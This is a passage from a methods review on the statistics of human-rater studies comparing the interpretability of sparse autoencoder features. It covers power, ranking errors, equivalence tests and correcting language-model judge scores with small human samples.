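About 65 participants per group passed the checks, and each did roughly 40 trials. If the features are treated as a sample, with the variances of the running example and a standard deviation of 0.05 for general skill, each gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The gap for ResNet-50 is then still more than three standard errors from zero, but the gap for VGG16 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. This standard error is probably too large, because each direction has a matching neuron. A mixed model could use the matching through an intercept and a slope for each pair, along with an intercept for each rater.

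The comparison between the two networks is less secure. Colin and colleagues report that the directions from ResNet-50 are more interpretable than those from VGG16, but their p-value of 0.016 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.03. The difference is 3.6 points, or 1.3 standard errors if the features are treated as a sample. Matching can't reduce the standard error here because the networks have no units in common.

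The conclusion that testing only neurons can hide differences between models is based on ResNet-50 leading significantly for directions but not for neurons. This doesn't directly test whether its lead differs between the two. ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points for directions and behind by 0.9 for neurons, a change of 4.5 points with a standard error of up to 4. A mixed model would test this change with an *interaction*, a term for how much the difference between networks depends on whether people saw directions or neurons.

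### Several pairs of methods

A study of three methods has three pairs to compare, so its p-values need a correction. Holm's correction, which Zimmermann and colleagues used, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is larger than 0.05/2 = 0.025.

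Steen and Markert used *Tukey's adjustment*, which is designed for comparing every method with every other. It raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.34 for three methods and to 3.10 for nine. To detect the same difference with the same power, a study of nine methods therefore needs about twice as many features and raters per method as a study of two.

Researchers can keep more power by planning fewer tests. A new method and eight older ones form 36 pairs, but only eight include the new method. If only those eight comparisons matter, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, instead of the 0.0014 required for all 36.

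Comparing more methods also adds parameters to the statistical model. With five methods, each rater has an intercept and four slopes, which means estimating five variances and ten correlations. If the methods share features, the features add another 15 parameters. Most studies are too small to estimate all 30, and removing the correlations leaves only the ten variances.

### What to report

Only 26 of the 95 rating studies in Steen and Markert's survey described in full which annotators judged which summaries. "Three judgements per summary" for 100 summaries can mean three annotators or 300. Barr and colleagues found a similar problem with models, as some papers said only that they had used random effects for participants and items. To plan a new study from an old one, other researchers need:

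- the numbers of features per method, raters, judgements per feature and trials per rater, before and after exclusions
- how the researchers chose the features and assigned them to raters, including any blocks
- the full model formula, with any terms they removed and why
- the difference in points, with its confidence interval and the number of comparisons they corrected for
- every variance estimate, including those close to zero, and whether it is in log-odds or points
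- the raw data, with one row per judgement and anonymous labels for raters, features and example sets, including rejected responses with the reason for rejection

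## How small studies put methods in the wrong order

A good analysis gives an accurate standard error, but in a small study it is large, and many readers will look only at which method scored higher. The chance that the worse method scores higher depends on the ratio of the true difference between the methods to the standard error.

### How often the worse method scores higher

Suppose that 20 raters judge 20 features from each method, with ten judgements per feature. Each rater does 20 trials, and the study collects 400 judgements. With the variances of the running example, the standard error of the difference is

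√(2 × [0.0225/20 + 0.0009/20 + 0.1375/200]) = 0.061

If method A is truly better by 3 points, repeats of this study would give differences that scatter around 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.061. Zero is about half a standard deviation below 0.03, so B would score higher in about 31% of repeats, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided the order. Two research teams that ran the study independently would agree on the order only 57% of the time.

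The next table shows what happens as the study grows. Each rater still does 20 trials, each feature still gets ten judgements, and A is still 3 points better.

| Features per method, and raters | Standard error | B scores higher | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.061 | 31% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.039 | 22% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.027 | 14% | 20% |
| 200 | 0.019 | 6% | 34% |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.7% | 69% |

A study can therefore be fairly good at identifying the better method even when its sample is too small to reliably show a statistically significant difference. Getting the order right 95% of the time takes about 220 features per method and 220 raters, while 80% power takes about 650 of each.

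A team that has to pick one of two methods, and has no other reason to prefer either, should pick the one that scored higher, even if the difference is not statistically significant. If it relies on the study with 20 features, it will often choose the worse method, but mostly when the two are so close that the mistake matters little. Averaged over repeats of the study, wrong choices lose at most about 1 point, whatever the true difference is.

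Readers take a published ranking as a finding about the methods and build on it. The variance formula gave a standard error of about 0.05, or 5 points, for the comparison of SAEExplainer with Claude. If SAEExplainer's explanations were truly better by 3 points, a repeat with new features and annotators would rank them below Claude's about 27% of the time.

### When the result is significant

A significant difference can still put the methods in the wrong order. In the study with 20 features, a difference has to reach 1.96 × 0.061, or about 12 points, to be significant. If A's true lead is 3 points, every significant difference is at least four times the true size. The average significant difference is nearly 15 points, about five times the true size, and B is ahead in about 9% of significant results.

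Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend checking studies for two kinds of error. A *Type S* (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. A *Type M* (magnitude) error is a significant result of the wrong size. The average Type M error is called the *exaggeration ratio*, which is the mean size of significant estimates divided by the true difference. To calculate both errors, a researcher assumes a true difference, imagines many repeats of the study with the same standard error, keeps only the significant results, and checks their direction and size.

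For the study with 20 features per method and 20 raters, the calculation gives these results:

| True difference | B scores higher | Power | Wrong sign, among significant results | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 43% | 5% | 32% | 14 |
| 3 points | 31% | 8% | 9% | 4.9 |
| 5 points | 21% | 13% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 10 points | 5% | 37% | 0.04% | 1.6 |
| 17 points | 0.3% | 80% | almost never | 1.1 |

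Exaggeration remains a problem at higher power than wrong signs do. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes serious when power is below 50%, and wrong signs only when it is below 10%. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) is a little stricter about signs, treating sign errors as negligible only above about 30% power, and notes that the average exaggeration can still be 1.4-fold at 50% power.

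Non-significant results also have a direction, and authors often report it. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) therefore defines the sign error for both significant and non-significant results. If A is truly better by 3 points, B still scores higher in 33% of the non-significant studies. In that case, a report that one method "scored slightly higher, though not significantly" names the worse method about one time in three.

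Gelman and Carlin developed the method for a survey of 2,972 people, which seemed to show that attractive parents have more daughters. Girls made up 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research rarely finds differences of more than 1 or 2 points in the share of girls. If the true difference were 1 point, nearly 3,000 people would be too few to measure it reliably, and a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be eight times too large on average.

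The difference assumed in a power calculation has to come from outside the study. A researcher who used the survey's own exaggerated estimate of 8 points would wrongly conclude that the survey had enough power. For a comparison of two SAE designs, earlier studies suggest trying differences of about 1 to 6 points.

Low power is common in other fields too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median clinical trial in its collection had a power of 13%, and that a significant result from such a trial would overestimate the effect 2.9-fold. The study with 20 features is comparable to such a trial when the true difference is 5 points.

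In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) explains that he does not normally use these calculations because they still depend on statistical significance, which he considers a bad way to summarise data. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) is surprised by this, given how firmly the original paper recommends them. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test whether a difference exceeds some minimum size. To warn of exaggeration, it favours reporting the *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that could have been significant.

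That last suggestion is easy to follow. A statement such as "only a difference of 12 points or more could have been significant" requires no assumption about the true difference, and readers can see from it that a study of two similar SAEs was too small. Calculating the chance of a wrong order does require such an assumption, but it avoids Gelman's objection because it doesn't depend on significance.

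### Ranking five methods

Papers that introduce a new SAE often compare it with several older ones. Suppose that the true scores of the methods are 3 points apart, so that the best of five is 12 points better than the worst. With 20 features per method, 20 raters who judge all the methods, and ten judgements per feature, the full order is right this often:

| Methods | Full order right | By guessing |
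|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 17% |
| 4 | 24% | 4% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.8% |

Five methods form ten pairs, and on average about two of those pairs are in the wrong order. Most of these errors are between methods next to each other in the true ranking. Each such pair is reversed 31% of the time, while the best method scores below the worst only about 2% of the time. A single reversed pair is enough to make the full ranking wrong.

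The best method comes first in 61% of studies. If the other four were each 3 points worse, this would fall to 40%, because any of the four could be tested on features that happen to favor it.

Equally good methods will still appear to differ. In a study of this size, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averages 10 points for five equally good methods and 5 points for two. A 10-point gap between first and last place among five methods is therefore unremarkable, but the same gap in a planned comparison of two methods would be some evidence of a difference.

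With ten times as many features and raters, a study would put all five methods in the right order 77% of the time. Most studies can't be that large and don't need to be, because it is usually enough to report which pairs of methods the data can separate and leave the others tied, as Zimmermann and colleagues in effect did for most of their nine vision models.

### The Gated SAE study

The two largest comparisons of SAE designs by human raters published in 2024 came from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind. In the first, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with standard ones, using 342 features and 12 rater slots across two language models.

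The study used features from SAEs trained at 27 places in the two models, so the result does not depend on one lucky training run. Each feature was judged once, which is the most efficient choice when features are easy to obtain. The researchers also formed 171 pairs, each with one Gated and one standard feature from the same place in the same model and judged by the same rater. A generous rater therefore raised both scores equally. The two features in a pair were unrelated, however, so pairing did not remove the chance that one was easier to interpret.

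The Gated features' lead of 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 2 had a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This is enough to work out what the study could detect:

1. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error was 0.26/3.29, or about 0.08.
2. The smallest detectable difference was 2.8 times that, or about 0.22, which is 11% of the scale.
3. Detecting a true difference of 0.13 would take a standard error of 0.13/2.8, or about 0.046. That requires about 500 pairs instead of 171.

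If the true difference is 0.13, the study had about 38% power. Its p-value of 0.060 is one-sided, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would have required a difference of at least 0.155, so even an estimate of exactly 0.13 would not have been significant. The true difference may also be smaller, since 0.13 is itself a noisy estimate. If the true difference is half that size, a new study would need about 2,000 pairs, and a repeat at the original size would rank the Gated SAEs lower about one time in five.

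The estimates for the two language models were almost the same, with separate confidence intervals both centred near 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.33 for Pythia-2.8B and −0.04 to 0.29 for Gemma-7B). This is mildly encouraging, but the intervals are so wide that such close agreement was partly luck.

The standard error is also somewhat too small, because the analysis treated the 171 pairs as independent. If the preference for Gated features varied between raters with a standard deviation of 0.2 on this scale, the standard error would be nearly 0.10 and the smallest detectable difference about 0.27.

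### Why "similar" does not mean equal

The second study, *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU SAEs and compared them with Gated and TopK SAEs. The researchers chose 81 SAEs, 27 of each design, to cover three layers, three kinds of activation and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. The shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" ratings were similar across the three designs, and the researchers concluded that the designs are similarly interpretable.

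With 135 ratings per design, similar results are likely even if the designs differ. Suppose the true share of "Yes" ratings is 65% for one design and 55% for another. Each observed share has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 8 points, so the two intervals would usually overlap. With half as many ratings, the intervals would be wider and overlap even more often. A non-significant difference should therefore not count as evidence that a new method is as good as an old one, because recruiting very few raters makes that result more likely even when the methods differ.

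The study can still rule out a large loss of interpretability. The smallest difference it could detect, estimated earlier at about 0.25, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.09, ignoring raters' leanings. It would almost certainly have detected a drop of 0.5, which is a quarter of the scale. This matters for the paper's main argument that JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct a model's activations more accurately without becoming much harder to understand.

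*Jumping Ahead* also includes an automated comparison with hundreds of times as many features as the human study. A language model explained 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, then used the explanations to predict when the features activate. Its predictions were slightly but noticeably better for JumpReLU SAEs than for Gated ones. The automated score may not measure what the raters judged, but the result shows how a small difference can appear in a larger comparison.

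An *equivalence test* can support a claim that two methods are about equally good. An ordinary test starts by assuming that there is no difference and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there *is* a difference that matters, so a small or noisy study fails to show equivalence. It works like this:

1. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
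2. One test checks whether the data rule out that A is worse than B by the margin or more.
3. A second test checks whether they rule out that A is better than B by the margin or more.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin.

This gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

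Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.1, or 5% of the scale. With a standard error of 0.09, the 90% interval would extend 0.15 in each direction. *Jumping Ahead* therefore could not have shown equivalence within 0.1 even if the designs had received identical scores. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the designs are truly equal, the standard error must be about 0.034 (the margin divided by 2.93), which takes about 900 ratings per design instead of 135.

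More ratings from the same five people might not be enough. If the gap between two designs varied from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 0.2, five raters would contribute a standard error of 0.2/√5, or 0.09, no matter how many features they judged.

In the running example, showing that two equal methods are within 5 points of each other takes about 265 features per method, with 100 raters and ten judgements per feature. Detecting a true difference of 5 points took 241. Showing that two methods are equally good therefore takes about as many features as showing that one is better, and slightly more if the margin equals the difference.

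The Gated SAE study does better by this standard. It describes Gated features as "at least comparable" to standard ones, a one-sided claim that needs only the second step above, a *non-inferiority test*. The lower end of the 90% interval was 0, so the data rule out nearly any loss of interpretability. The upper end was 0.26, so the study did not show that the two designs are equal, and it did not claim to.

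### Small studies with other aims

Several studies from 2026 had even fewer raters or features, but most of them used people to check an automatic score rather than to rank methods. It would be unfair to judge those studies by whether they could detect a 3-point difference.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a September 2026 study of tree branches and bodies of water, began with 21 participants and kept the 16 whose explanations were specific enough. These participants and a language model guessed how strongly each feature would respond to different parts of an image. To see whether people and the model do well on the same images, the researchers correlated their scores across 14 images. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, and the paper calls this estimate imprecise.

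The interval is also calculated as if the 14 images were independent, although they illustrate only two features. The researchers chose both features from among the most strongly activating ones in a single SAE. The paper then uses the automatic score to compare three kinds of SAE, but the participants saw features from only one kind. Their answers are modest evidence that the score tracks human understanding for features like these, but they provide no evidence about which kind of SAE people would understand best.

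In *From Input to Output*, also from September 2026, two researchers rated 40 features, which they had selected to include low, middling and high automatic scores. This is sensible for testing a score, because a random sample might contain few bad features. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched the automatic ones for 38 and 37 of the 40 features. The 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 40 is about 80% to 97%. Because of how they were selected, the 40 features are unsuitable for estimating an average over the dictionary, which the study did not try to do.

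*C²R*, from June 2026, does compare methods, but it uses a language model as the judge. Its three annotators only checked that judge, whose answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. The paper reports that its change to SAE training has no significant effect on interpretability, based on 128 features per SAE. If features vary as much as in the running example, a comparison with that many features can only detect differences of about 5 points or more, even with a perfect judge, because the result depends on which features are sampled. Without an equivalence margin, the paper has again failed to find a difference, which is not evidence that the methods are equal.

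### Human ratings in language research

Researchers who compare programs for writing or translating text have faced the same problem for longer. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined papers from a large 2019 conference on language processing. They found 41 papers that used rating scales to compare a new model with the best older one, with 117 such comparisons in total. They converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

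People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments, and more than 200 in only 18%. Three was the most common number of ratings per item and also the most common total number of raters in an experiment. The papers didn't report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the total number of raters for 28%.

Card and colleagues then simulated experiments using variances they estimated from several large sets of ratings. The simulations allowed for differences between items, between raters, and in how raters and items responded to the two models. With the higher variances, typical of most the datasets, three raters and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a difference below 0.2, or 20% of the scale. With the lower variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items.

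The running example gives a similar result. With three raters judging 100 features from each method, the smallest detectable difference is about 12 points by the simple formula, and roughly 18 after allowing for the uncertainty from having only three raters. This design, which is typical of language research, would therefore miss most of the differences that earlier studies have found between SAEs.

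If only good results get published, small studies should report larger differences than big ones. Card and colleagues found a slight trend in that direction, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.32). The reported differences varied more among the smallest studies, as expected from noise.

They recommend more raters per item. But every rater in their simulations judges every item, so the recommendation may reflect a need for more people rather than more ratings of each item, as with the chatbot conversations discussed earlier.

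### Measuring whether a ranking would repeat

Riley and colleagues studied the stability of rankings directly. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated text segments from professional translators, covering 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators rated each document. They then repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and see whether those studies agreed on the ranking.

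Their measure, the *stable ranking probability*, compares pairs of studies with the same design. It is the share of pairs in which every significant difference in the first study has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. The researchers preferred it to an ordinary correlation between rankings, which made all designs look good because some systems were so much better than others that almost any study could detect the difference.

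Stable ranking probability suits a comparison of many systems with some large gaps between them. It would be misleading for two similar SAEs, because a study that finds no significant differences automatically counts as stable. With a true difference of 3 points, the study with 20 features per method would have a stable ranking probability of 97%, even though it puts the methods in the wrong order 31% of the time. A better measure for two methods is how often two studies agree on the order, which here is 57% of the time.

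The stable ranking probability for English–German was about twice as high when the same translator rated all systems' translations of a document as when the researchers assigned translations to raters without any restriction. A third arrangement, which gave each rater equally many translations from every system but of different documents, was much better than no restriction and usually a little worse than having one translator rate every system on the same document.

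Both arrangements can be used in interpretability studies. Full matching is possible only in a shared-feature comparison, and even then raters would remember a feature when they saw its next explanation. The third arrangement works for any comparison, including one between two dictionaries, because it only requires each rater to judge the same number of features from each method.

Riley and colleagues also base their advice to collect single ratings on these simulations, in which rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

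They also recommend giving all raters the same amount of work, though the evidence is mixed. Equal workloads made the English–German rankings more stable but the English–Chinese rankings less stable. They suspect this happened because the English–Chinese raters disagreed a lot about individual documents but agreed about the systems overall. Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread helped a little in well-designed studies and much more in badly designed ones. In an interpretability study, rescaling is safe only if each rater sees a similar mix of methods. If some raters saw only method A, giving every rater the same average would erase the difference between the methods.

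These results come from trained translators marking errors in text, with at most three ratings per document. Ratings from paid online workers who judge features may be noisier. Riley and colleagues also warn that a stable ranking can be wrong. For example, shortcuts in the two-choice task could favour the same method every time the study is repeated.

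## Combining a small human sample with language-model judgements

Language models can take the same tests as human raters for thousands of features at little cost. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, one model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which of 14 text sequences activate it. Scores like these measure how coherent a feature is to a language model, which may differ from how coherent it is to people. Researchers can combine the two kinds of score by having a model score a large set of features and people score a random subset, then using the human scores to correct the model's average.

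### The corrected average

Suppose a model judge scores 3,840 of method A's features and their average score is 0.70. People then score 50 of these features, drawn at random. On those 50, people average 0.81 and the model averages 0.72, so the model's scores are 0.09 too low on average. Adding 0.09 to 0.70 gives a corrected average of 0.79. This is lower than the raw human average because the 50 features were probably slightly easier than the rest, given that the model scored them 0.02 above its overall average.

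If N features have model scores and people rate n of them, the formula is

corrected average = average model score on all N features + average of (human score − model score) on the n features

The researcher calculates this separately for A and B and subtracts one from the other. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in 1976. Machine learning researchers developed it again in 2023 and called it *prediction-powered inference*.

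A poor model judge could add more noise than it removes, so a refined version multiplies every model score by a weight. A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. Let ρ be the correlation between human and model scores across the features of one method. The best weight is ρ times the standard deviation of the human scores, divided by that of the model scores. The variance of the corrected average is then

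(variance of human feature scores/n) × [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

When the model scores many more features than the human raters do, n/N is close to zero and the variance of the estimate is multiplied by about 1 − ρ². The model's scores account for a share ρ² of the variance in human scores, and the large sample estimates the average of that part almost exactly, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the part the model's scores don't explain. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that for two independent groups, such as the features of two dictionaries, each group's variance shrinks according to its own correlation.

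The table shows how many ordinary human-rated features each human-rated feature is worth:

| Correlation ρ | Unlimited model-scored features | 100 human-rated features out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.74 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.85 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 5.3 |

The model's scores don't reduce the effect of the raters' leanings, so a study with very few raters is as limited by them as it would be without the model, however good the judge is.

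### How well models and people agree about features

Paulo and Belrose also gave their intruder test to the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Across the 56 features, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.85. The ordinary correlation, which the variance formula uses, was 0.84.

A correlation from 56 features is fairly uncertain. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.85, z is 1.256 and its standard error is 1/√53, or 0.137. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.91. Each human-rated feature could therefore be worth anything from 2.3 to 5.8 ordinary ones. (For a rank correlation, the true interval is slightly wider.)

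The result may also depend on who the raters are. In a smaller test with 40 features and three to five trials each, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The first correlation would make a human-rated feature worth 3.8 ordinary ones, and the second would make it worth 1.9.

In *C²R*, the judge, GPT-5-mini, had correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86 with the three annotators, an average of 0.74. With only 30 features, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.74 is 0.52 to 0.87, which corresponds to a gain of 1.4 to 4.1 times. The judge's 97.3% match with the annotators on individual answers is a poor guide to the gain. The model scores averaged about 92% correct, so two judges could agree on nearly every answer without agreeing about which features are difficult.

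Both studies pooled features from different SAEs. Paulo and Belrose used SAEs from four layers of a small language model, while *C²R* used two kinds of SAE at five levels of sparsity. Pooling can make the correlation too high to use for planning, because the pooled correlation also reflects agreement about which SAE is better overall. The corrected average is calculated within one method, so it benefits only from agreement about that method's own features.

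For example, suppose people and a model judge both score SAE features 0.20 higher than neurons on average. Within each group, human and model scores each have a standard deviation of 0.15, and their correlation is 0.50. Pooling the groups raises the correlation to 0.65. A researcher who planned with 0.65 would expect the model's scores to make each human-rated feature worth 1.7 features rated by people alone. The correct figure is 1.3, so the researcher would have people rate about a quarter too few features.

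In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), an automatic score based on word overlap agreed well with people about which question-answering systems were better, but its correlation with human judgements across the answers of a single system was only 0.31. In *C²R*, the average model scores of the two kinds of SAE differed by 0.3 points, so pooling the two kinds probably made little difference, though pooling the five sparsity levels might have mattered.

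### How many human judgements to collect per feature

The correlation also depends on how many judgements each human score averages. Chaganty and colleagues separate the real differences between items from the noise in human judgements, which no automatic score can predict. With k judgements per feature, the variance of the corrected average becomes

[feature variance × (1 − ρₜ²) + judgement variance/k]/n

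where ρₜ is the correlation between the model's scores and the features' true scores. In most of the tasks that Chaganty and colleagues tested, the noise in a judgement was about as large as the real differences, so even a perfect automatic score would only have roughly doubled the value of each judgement. The scores available in 2018 were far from perfect and reduced costs by only 7% to 13%.

The running example has much more noise than that. With one judgement per feature, a perfect model judge would make each human-rated feature worth only 1.16 ordinary ones. With ten judgements per feature, the correlation between human and model scores cannot exceed 0.79. A correlation of 0.85 was possible in the intruder study because its features differed more in coherence and most had 10 to 20 trials. Researchers who collect one judgement per feature should therefore not plan on a correlation of 0.85.

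Suppose that ρₜ is 0.89, which gives a correlation of 0.70 with human scores based on ten judgements. To detect a difference of 5 points with 100 raters and a very large number of model-scored features, the running example needs these numbers:

| Judgements per feature | Features per method, people only | Features per method, with model | Total judgements, people only | Total judgements, with model |
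|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,064 | 946 | 2,128 | 1,892 |
| 3 | 455 | 336 | 2,730 | 2,016 |
| 10 | 241 | 123 | 4,820 | 2,460 |
| 30 | 180 | 62 | 10,800 | 3,720 |

One judgement per feature still needs the fewest judgements in total, but collecting more per feature now increases the total much less. Going from one to ten raises it by 30% with the model and by 127% without it. This is because the model accounts for much of the variation between features, so noise in the judgements is a larger part of what remains. If showing people one more feature costs as much as one judgement, using the model raises the best number of judgements per feature from 2.5 to 5.4. The cost of adding a feature may be lower, though, because the researcher has to prepare examples for every model-scored feature anyway.

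In the most recent study of these methods, *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) combined human and model labels of news sentences, online comments and protest reports to estimate regression coefficients. In simulations with a budget of 500 human judgements, they compared one vote on each of 500 texts with five votes on each of 100. The typical error was about 3.7 percentage points with one vote per text and about 8 with five. Because this comparison was simulated, it does not settle the question by experiment.

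The two designs estimate different things, so this result supports single votes less strongly than it appears to. One vote estimates what a single person would answer, while five votes estimate what the majority would answer. Majorities exaggerate trends, and in the simulation a true slope of 0.18 for single votes became 0.25 for majorities. Wang and Li therefore warn against reading the results as a comparison of more texts with more votes. An average share of correct answers avoids this problem because it has the same expected value for any number of judgements, so the formula above is a better guide for coherence scores.

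Their main result is that recording the probability the model gives to each possible answer, instead of only its top choice, reduced the human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for the news sentences and 7% to 11% for the protest reports, at the budgets they highlight. For the online comments, the saving was between zero and 6%. In an intruder test, a researcher could likewise get the model's probability that each of the five snippets is the intruder, which takes no extra human time.

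### When the judge favours one method

Suppose people find the features from methods A and B equally coherent, but a model judge scores A's features 3 points too low and B's 8 points too low. The model's scores put A ahead by 5 points, and scoring more features only makes this false difference more statistically significant.

Such a bias is plausible. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that model judges tend to favour longer answers, confident answers and their own answers. Claude might therefore prefer its own explanations to SAEExplainer's if it judged both. A judge could also favour a dictionary with many features for computer code if it recognises code patterns more easily than people do.

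A model judge can agree closely with people and still produce false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected model scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as "almost perfect". The rate returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a less noisy judge agrees better with people but also makes any constant bias stand out more. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same problem in real ratings of translations, where the 95% confidence intervals from one model judge's scores contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

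Using a second model judge is not enough, because both may have the same bias. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models rated 25 features from each SAE design without knowing which design each feature came from, and their scores correlated at 0.74. This shows that the ratings are fairly consistent, but not that people would agree with them. In the intruder study, the four larger language models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with people. Part of that gap is noise, because people did fewer trials than the models.

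A small human sample may not reveal the bias either. Suppose that people rate 30 features per method in the running example, with ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.70 with the model. The estimate of how much the model favours one method then has a standard error of at least 3.5 points, so a test would detect a bias of 5 points at most 30% of the time. Researchers should therefore apply the correction whether or not a test finds bias.

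The annotator check in *C²R* has this limitation. The judge disagreed with people on only 2.7% of answers. But if each kind of SAE supplied half of the answers and every disagreement favoured the same kind, the comparison would shift by about 5 points, while the observed gap was 0.3 points.

Correcting a model's labels can increase the total error when the human sample is very small. In one of Wang and Li's simulations, people labelled only 50 texts, with five votes each. Correction reduced the largest bias from 10.2 percentage points to 0.4, but it was so noisy that the typical total error rose from 7.0 to 11.4. With 250 labelled texts, the error fell to 5.0. A researcher who only wants the best guess might sometimes do better without the correction, but cannot know this in advance. The uncorrected confidence interval also doesn't account for the bias, which would recur if the study were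 repeated with the same judge.

### Setting up the study

The correction works only if the human-rated features are a random sample of the model-scored ones. If people mainly rate features that were hard for the model to score, the average difference between human and model scores will not apply to the rest. Arawjo recommends 30 or more human-rated items per condition, and never fewer than 15. The squared correlation should be at least 0.4 (ρ of about 0.63). If it is below 0.2, the model is not worth using.

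Researchers should also write and adjust the judge's instructions using features outside the human-rated sample. If they keep changing the instructions until the judge agrees with people on that sample, its errors will be smaller there than on the rest of the dictionary, and the correction will be too small.

The standard formulas for the corrected average treat the human scores as independent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge leaving out disagreement between annotators. To account for raters' individual tendencies, a researcher can subtract the weighted language-model score from each human judgement and fit a linear mixed-effects model to the results, with raters and features as random factors. The researcher then adds back the weighted difference between the two methods' average language-model scores to get the corrected comparison.

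In a shared-feature comparison, the researcher should apply the correction to the difference between the two methods' scores on each feature. The gain then depends on how well the model predicts these differences. A model that can tell easy features from hard ones may have a correlation of 0.85 with human raters under each method separately but still help little, because a feature's general difficulty cancels out in the difference.
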